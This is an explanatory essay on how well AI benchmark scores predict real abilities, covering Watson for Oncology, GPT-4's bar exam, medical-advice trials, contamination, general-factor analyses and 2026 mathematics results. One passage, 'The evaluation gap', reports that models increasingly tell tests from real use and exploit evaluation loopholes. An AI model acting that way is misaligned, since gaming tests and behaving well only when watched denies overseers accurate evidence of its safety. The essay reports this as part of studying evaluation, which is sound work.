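| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
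| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 110 | 6% |

Zhou and colleagues call this highly concordant, though it is generous to count "for consideration" as agreement. Agreement also varied by disease. The doctors' choice fell into one of the top two categories for 91% of patients with stage I to III breast cancer, but for 42% (18 of 43) of those with stage IV stomach cancer. At a Danish hospital that decided not to buy the system, agreement was about 33%.

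None of these numbers measures whether patients did better. Since Watson's advice came from doctors in New York, the studies mostly compared how doctors in different countries treat cancer. A disagreement might mean that Watson was wrong, that the local doctors were wrong, or that a national insurer didn't pay for the drug.

The product still had some use. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time, which gave patients access to specialist expertise. But that expertise came from Memorial Sloan Kettering and owed little to Watson's skill at quizzes.

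MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tried to build its own adviser with IBM and shelved the project after spending more than three years and $60 million. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that "teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought", because medical records are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. The project was also allegedly mismanaged, so its failure may not have been purely technical. IBM says it was separate from Watson for Oncology. By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M.

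### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 on the essay half, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

A percentile depends on who else is in the comparison, and OpenAI did not explain how it had arrived at this one. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced it to a chart for people who took the Illinois exam in February. Most February candidates have already failed the July exam, and they score much lower than the July group. Martínez recalculated the percentile for more suitable groups:

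| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve, on which 62% of candidates score below 298 and 31% score below the pass mark of 270. Of the 69% who pass, GPT-4 therefore beats

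$$\frac{62-31}{100-31} \approx 45\%$$

(Martínez also gives this figure as 48%.)

The essay score is less certain than the rest. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays compared them with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines. Other lawyers checked some of the grades without knowing whose work they were reading, but none of the graders reported having the training that official examiners receive. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

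GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 71% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 80% when given worked examples and tailored instructions. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. Even a score on a fixed set of questions therefore partly measures elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance.

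GPT-4 almost certainly passed the bar exam, since the essay grades would have to be very wrong to bring its score below 270. But passing is weaker evidence of legal ability for GPT-4 than for a person. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work. People also take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. On the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work, GPT-4 did worse than most people who pass.

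These numbers are for a model from 2023, and current models would presumably score much higher. Higher scores would not make the exam a better test of whether a system can interview a client or meet a filing deadline.

### Medical advice for the public

The clearest evidence that an exam can miss an important ability comes from a randomised trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten short cases, such as a patient with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

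The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Each had to name the conditions they thought relevant and decide what to do. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

Given the full text of the cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

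The transcripts show where the knowledge went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss came from participants leaving out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never supplied more symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about. The rest came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were barely better than that at picking out the right ones.

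The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The multiple-choice medical exam questions that developers use as benchmarks don't test whether candidates can take a history from a worried patient. The researchers gave the models 236 such questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of about 60%, but in several cases participants succeeded less than 20% of the time on a condition where the model scored above 80%. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but its results for each case had no relationship with those of real people.

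The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they received every detail when working alone but had to rely on the participants for details in conversation. But they would have to rely on real patients in the same way. A more serious limitation is that the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking questions. Exam scores can't show whether they are, which is why Bean, Payne and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release.

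### Contamination and shortcuts

In these three cases, the systems had the skill that the test measured, and the mistake was to assume they had others. Sometimes the score itself is misleading.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. A simple model shows its effect. Suppose a system has memorised a share c of the questions and gets a share a of unfamiliar ones right. Its score is

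$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

If an AI system can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised the answers to a quarter of a test, it scores about 70%. An evaluator who sees only the score can't distinguish this system from one that has memorised nothing and can answer 70% of unfamiliar questions.

Students also practise on old exam papers, but a model's training data can include most of the public internet. Benchmark questions spread online as people discuss them, so they can end up in training data even when developers act in good faith. Most developers do not track or disclose this contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

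A subtler form of this problem can occur even when no test questions have been copied into the training data. If researchers spend years choosing methods because they raise the score on one benchmark, those methods will suit that benchmark better than they suit the ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that makes leaked copies easy to find in training data.

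Shortcut learning is a different problem, in which a system learns to rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, rather than on the intended ability, as the skin cancer classifier did with rulers. This can happen even when the system has never seen the test questions. It does well on new questions that share the feature and badly on questions that lack it.

Questions written for people can contain unintended clues. For example, American school mathematics contests that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model could do well on those and fail on problems that require the same reasoning with larger numbers. Researchers can expose both contamination and shortcuts by retesting with slightly altered questions.

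### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for a failure that could occur even if the test questions were carefully protected. They call it "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great. A model shows Potemkin understanding when it answers a concept's keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept.

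In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When asked whether its own poem rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, produce new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models got 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong, and just over a quarter of the classification questions. The published rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1.

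The paper answers two objections. One is that a definition is too easy a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times. The researchers therefore required models to classify several examples correctly as well, and found that this only modestly improved their later performance. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time would manage that only about 35% of the time, since

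$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The other objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is a good one. But they did not give the tasks to people. Plenty of students can define a Shakespearean sonnet and then write one with faulty metre, and psychologists can disagree about whether an anonymous Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy. Without a human score, it is hard to say how much of the 40% is specific to machines.

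Another problem is that the paper's automatic tests, in which models judged their own work, gave conflicting results. One test measured how often a model disagreed with itself about examples it had produced, and another did much the same with questions and answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were the two worst of nine models on the first test and among the best three on the second. Measures of such similar things should roughly agree, a standard known as convergent validity, so at least one of these tests is doubtful.

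The rhyme and similar examples still show that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. How often this happens in late-2026 models is unknown, because all the models tested are at least a year and a half old.

### How carefully researchers validate benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues also checked whether benchmark developers do this kind of work. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

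| What the article did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence or an argument that it measured this | 53% |
| Compared the results with similar benchmarks | 35% |
| Compared the results with people's | 32% |
| Used statistical tests or reported uncertainty | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. About 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain, and 38% used human exams or other existing material, which also makes contamination more likely.

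These figures are indirect evidence about the tests because they describe what researchers wrote, and a benchmark can be valid or invalid whether or not its makers argued for its validity. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. Two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately.

Whether a benchmark score is valid evidence depends on which ability it is said to measure, as the review's discussion of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, shows. The reviewers consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They are less satisfied with its use as a test of "logical reasoning", which requires evidence that skill at these problems transfers to reasoning more broadly, because GSM8K's makers never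 showed that the two go together.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmark makers have responded to rising scores by writing harder questions. The best-known attempt is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper of the same name, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of about 74% for a model that could use tools.

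Part of this rise was to be expected, because the test's makers had rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which kept the first scores low. The two results also come from different conditions, since tools can supply facts and calculations that a model would otherwise have to produce alone. Outside reviewers have disputed the test's answers to some of the chemistry and biology questions, so a correct response can be marked wrong.

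None of this is enough to explain so large an improvement in under two years. Models can now answer most of the questions in a set that specialists designed to be too hard for them, so the 8% did not show a lasting limit.

The rise in scores is much weaker evidence about professional work. Every exam question has a definite answer that somebody already knew, and the exam writer chose what to ask. Phan and colleagues warned that a high score would not by itself show an ability to do independent research. A scientist with a vague problem has to work out which question is worth answering, and may spend weeks on the wrong one before realizing it.

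### What benchmark scores can predict

Benchmarks are generally more reliable for ranking models than for deciding what job a model could do, so even a test with poor validity can be informative. On Martínez's corrected figures for the bar exam, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd. The exam may be a bad guide to whether GPT-4 could practise law, but it correctly showed that GPT-4 was far better with legal questions than its predecessor.

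Test scores predict performance on similar questions. As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. When a benchmark consists of real work, that prediction is all an employer needs. One benchmark in Bean, Kearns and colleagues' review asks models to turn a plain-language request into a correct database query. Someone who writes such queries for work can treat the score as a direct estimate of the model's usefulness, as long as the test requests resemble their own.

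Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that the systems behind the rising scores have become useful. In some studies, programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster, and other studies found gains in customer service, consulting and professional writing. But in another, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed they were working faster. Such results show that scores and usefulness have risen over the same period, but not that a model with a higher score is more useful. In one study they cite, a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help.

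### The evaluation gap

A system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice, a wider problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They attribute it to outdated benchmarks, contamination and tests that cover too narrow a set of tasks. Real work also contains obstacles that test writers tend to remove. In one study, a pop-up advertisement on a website derailed an AI agent's whole task. In another, an agent's code did what it was supposed to but needed considerable human work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

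An average score can also hide that a system works better for some people than for others. One group of models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A score based mostly on questions about the United States would be of very little use to someone in Addis Ababa.

In safety testing, the gap between test results and behavior in real use has another cause. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An exam for people would also lose much of its value if candidates behaved well only while watched, but examiners have centuries of experience with how people cheat.

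Usually the gap makes systems look better than they are, but a test can also underestimate them. Results depend on the prompt, the tools and how much computing power a model may use before answering, so a failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the system lacks the ability. Negative findings also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics problems that require novel insight. By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved several of the most famous ones.

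## Whether abilities in AI systems rise together

One exam result is weak evidence about a whole profession, but developers test language models on dozens of benchmarks, and the scores can show whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. If they do, success on one test is evidence about untested tasks, even if nobody knows why the abilities are correlated. This argument is the best defence of the second premise of the skill-to-agency inference.

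### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose five imaginary models have each taken three tests, scored out of 100:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 50 |

The models that are good at mathematics are mostly good at law. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfectly in step). To calculate it, convert each score to a standard score z, its distance from the test's average in standard deviations. Then multiply each model's two standard scores and average the results over all n models:

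$$r_{xy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} z_{mx}\,z_{my}$$

A correlation matrix lists r for every pair of tests:

| | Mathematics | Law | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Law | 0.90 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Clocks | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1 |

The square of r is the share of the variance in one test that the other accounts for. Here, mathematics scores account for 81% of the variance in law scores but only 15% in clock-reading scores.

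Principal component analysis condenses the matrix further. The first principal component is the weighted sum of standard scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. In this example it is

$$G = 0.64\,z_{\text{maths}} + 0.64\,z_{\text{law}} + 0.43\,z_{\text{clocks}}$$

Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total is 3. G has a variance of 2.16, or 72% of the total. If the tests had nothing in common, G would account for only a third. The next component accounts for another 25% and contrasts clock reading with the other two tests, so model D scores highest on it.

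When every test has a positive weight and the first component is this large, psychologists say there is a general factor. Many use factor analysis instead, a related method that first sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares. The two methods give somewhat different percentages.

### How strongly models' scores correlate

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in 591 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, history, ethics, health, reading and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor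 accounts for 40–50% of the variance.

The choice of tests explains some of this difference. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, which makes them practically one test. Longer tests also give more reliable scores, which correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac found only one separate ability under the general factor, a mixture of knowledge and reading, instead of the four they had expected.

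Newer studies have found even larger factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten common benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard that includes tests of paid work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered six areas of creativity.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the largest dimension |
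|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |

(Zhu counts the same model at different effort settings separately.)

The studies used different methods, so the ranking in the last column means little. But in all of them, a single dimension accounts for most of the differences among language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that a single number leaves out most of the information if abilities correlate weakly, but language models' abilities on these tests do not correlate weakly.

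The research organisation Epoch AI checked whether the correlations hold across subjects. It sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics was therefore almost as informative about its rank in coding as about its rank on another mathematics test. The individual correlations are rough, because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

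People may generalise too little from one job to another, at least when the system is a language model and the jobs resemble benchmarks. In Biswas and colleagues' study, people carried over 3 to 4 of every 10 points from their estimate for one job to their estimate for the next. If scores on both jobs were equally spread out and correlated at 0.68, the right amount would be nearly 7.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

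Leading models tend to master a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so old and new models rarely take the same tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts them on one scale anyway, using models that took both old and new tests as links. Its formula resembles the item response theory that Kelly and colleagues applied to people's expectations:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

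C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a_b is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%.

On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The size of a point depends on the formula, so a gain from 150 to 160 isn't necessarily as useful as one from 160 to 170. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) rebuilt the index to better estimate its uncertainty.

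Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that models' actual scores are very close to those the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts. This makes the ECI a good guide to models that are far apart, but it is less helpful for choosing between the leaders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. But *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on the company's own index. Both indexes average over many tests, and the choice of tests was enough to reverse the order.

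### How much of the factor is just progress

If a table mixes language models from 2020 and 2025, every pair of tests will correlate because the newer models are better at almost everything, even if models released at the same time have quite different strengths. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies in the same way, because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that this effect raises correlations between benchmarks with results from many years.

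One remedy is to compare only models from the same period. The complexity scientist David Krakauer did this in *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI*, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Period | Models | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
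| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. But four models are far too few to show this. With so few, the largest component would account for about 60% of the variance on average even if the four tests were unrelated. A figure of 64% is therefore compatible with almost any relationship between the tests, as Krakauer partly acknowledges by calling the results provisional. When Krakauer added the models to a single pool one by one, the largest component's share never dropped below 90%.

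The paper's other sign of hidden specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After Krakauer removed the general factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively. But when the removed factor weights five tests almost equally, each model's remainders add up to about zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one test must have negative ones elsewhere. By arithmetic alone, the average correlation among five such remainders is about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative: hard mathematics with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with coding.

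Another remedy keeps all the models but subtracts the trend over time. For each benchmark, researchers estimate the score they would expect from a model's release date, then correlate only the differences between the actual and expected scores. In Krakauer's data on 19 models and five benchmarks, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's larger and newer sample, it reduced the first factor's share from 75% to 60% of the variance that the tests have in common, though the margin of error includes no reduction. In both cases, the standard statistical check still found only one factor.

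The adjustment may even overcorrect, because much of the difference between newer and older models is real improvement. Either way, progress over time inflates the general factor but doesn't create it.

### Model size and the structured capabilities model

Model size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values that training sets. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a general factor may therefore largely stand in for size, which developers already know without testing.

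Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average rank correlation between them was 0.64, and 0.48 after he took out the effect of size. Ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. He then fitted what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores:

$$c_k = w_k \log n + u_k, \qquad s'_i = \sum_k \ell_{ik}\,c_k + \varepsilon_i$$

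Here n is the number of parameters, c_k is ability k, and u_k is the part of that ability that size doesn't explain. The score s′_i on task i is a weighted sum of the abilities plus measurement error. The prime means that Kearns first stretched scores near the guessing level and near 100%, where real differences between models produce only small differences in score.

In this model the dominant factor split into two, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Stretching the scores seems to have caused the split, because Kearns also fitted a version with the stretched scores and no term for size, and its dominant factor split almost identically, into 41% and 37%. The split is therefore not good evidence that the general factor was an artefact of size, and the number of factors can depend on a technical choice about how to treat scores. The structured model also predicted withheld tasks with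 a lower average error than an earlier method, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

Zhu wanted to know whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that a general score misses. Four of the 12 tests were of this kind, covering professional assignments, command-line work, and customer service conversations that require software tools.

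Zhu's structural test checks whether the work benchmarks form a factor of their own. To decide how many factors were real, Zhu generated random tables of the same shape and kept only components with more variance than chance would usually produce. The second component had a variance of 0.91, well below the cutoff of 1.57, so the test found no separate factor for paid work.

The predictive test estimates scores on one hidden benchmark from scores on the other 11. For the work benchmarks, a simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variance, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it held individually for three of the four work benchmarks.

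Both results can be right because the structural test checks whether a second dimension stands out from the noise in just 96 rows of data, while the predictive test checks only whether small extra dimensions improve predictions at all. Similarly, a clothing shop might find that one size number captures most of the differences between its customers, with no clear second dimension, and still fit them slightly better by also measuring their arms.

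The three factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better, so their advantage isn't limited to paid work. The scores therefore contain more than one dimension, but the extra ones aren't specifically economic. The advantage also reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse overall, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

The 77% matters more to the second premise than the extra four points do, because it means a model's other results are a good guide to how it will do on a test that resembles office work. However, the 11 predictors always included the other three work benchmarks, and Zhu did not withhold all four at once.

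A single success is less informative than 11. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, the average of k tests accounts for this share of the variance in another:

$$\frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, one test accounts for 62% of the variance in scores on another, and 11 tests together account for 77%. A single result is still strong evidence about how a system will score on another test from the same collection.

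These figures apply only to the kind of system in the table, models that developers built to handle many kinds of text. Stockfish and AlphaFold don't appear in any of these studies because they can't take tests such as a law exam. An evaluator can use the correlations after seeing a language model pass one test, but not after seeing an unfamiliar machine win at Go.

### Deep and contingent worlds

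Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together in this world because developers work on all the abilities at once to meet customers' demand for models that can do everything.

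The difference matters for inferring agency from skill, because in the deep world success at one task is evidence about tasks that nobody trained the model to do, while in the contingent world it is evidence only about the other tasks that developers cared about. Success in a field where developers have worked hard, as with the mathematical results of 2026, is compatible with both worlds.

Psychologists have long known of a case between these extremes. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 70 of them. Two tests will share about 49, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. That is close to what Ilić and Gignac found in language models.

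The general component accounted for about half the variance in Epoch AI's data, and Epoch's own evidence for the contingent world comes from the rest. Models that scored high on the second component did relatively well on tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer, and relatively poorly on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, so Epoch calls this component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding without investing similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

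This is weak evidence, as Epoch AI says. The component was barely larger than chance would produce, and Epoch had filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models. The data also covered only models up to late 2025. Lee's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering in 2026 still showed a milder version of the pattern. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, with 170, but Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

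Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if training in one area improved abilities in many others. But they might do it even then, because the training would still help in the target industry.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that can't have been in their training data, and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

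Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running this test when they adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. The tasks are finding the missing shape in a grid (Raven's matrices), searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). Both correlations are imprecise because the sample of models is so small.

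A training experiment would be more direct than benchmark tables, which show which abilities occur together but not why. A developer could give one copy of a model extra training in a single skill, leave another copy alone, and test both on unrelated tasks. If the gains spread widely, that would support the deep world.

### People and models on one scale

AI models can show a general factor without having a human pattern of abilities. In the invented table at the start, taking 30 points off every model's clock score would make all five models terrible at reading clocks, but the correlations and the general factor would stay the same. Correlations depend only on how the models compare with one another on each test, so the general factor can be strong however uneven each model's abilities are.

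Haznitrama and colleagues compared their ten models with small groups of people. People solved 81% of Raven's matrices in a picture version and about 44% in a text version, while models generally did better with text. In the search for tokens, people had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, but scored almost perfectly once they had a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

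The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. The pattern for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's patterns matched one another. The other eight models either showed no relationship to the human pattern or did relatively better where people struggled. Most of the models date from 2025, and the two that resembled people were among the strongest, so newer models may be more humanlike in this respect.

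The same mismatch makes it hard to put people and models on one scale. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both groups. A 2026 extension of the ECI to nine groups of people therefore replaced its single measure of ability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. In late August 2026, it placed the leading models above every human group in scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists in agentic work, and below experts on puzzles.

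These placements are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, so the calculation needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

The puzzle result may already be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same family of abstract puzzles. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, the foundation that runs the test recorded that score with a setup adapted to the model's provider, and 62.7% with its standard setup. How Astra compares with people on these puzzles therefore depends partly on which setup is fair.

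## Whether superhuman mathematics predicts other abilities

In 2026, language models began solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. A model's score on mathematics benchmarks is a good predictor of its scores on other benchmarks, but most benchmark questions have answers that somebody already knew. It is much less clear whether the new results predict success at other kinds of work, such as running a research project.

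Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists he knew would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems each with a $1 million prize. He has little patience with people who name a test, watch an AI system pass it, and then say the test never mattered.

This complaint about consistency is fair, and anyone who believed that only a general system could solve such a problem should now raise their estimate of the system's generality. But naming a test in advance doesn't make it a good test of generality. Hofstadter also named his test in advance, and a chess program passed it without being able to say what checkmate is.

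### What AI proved and who organised the work

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force, the equations can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who used AI heavily, released a proof of blowup with no outside force.

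The October release was larger. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an unreleased internal model and reports that they took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

| Project | Who did the work | What checked it |
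|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June | four AI systems, on ten problems from mathematicians | expert graders |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September | about 10,000 agents | a computer |
| OpenAI's release, October | mostly one agent per result | a computer, for 42% of the problems |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force, November | two mathematicians with AI | a computer |

The computer checks use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify line by line. People chose the problems in all four projects.

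First Proof, the only one of the four designed as a test, now mostly shows how fast AI's mathematical ability changed. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems. It used ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and could consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck. Without the council, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The systems were good at finding obscure references and persisting with well-known techniques. One completed an approach that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to try.

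### How many problems fell in October

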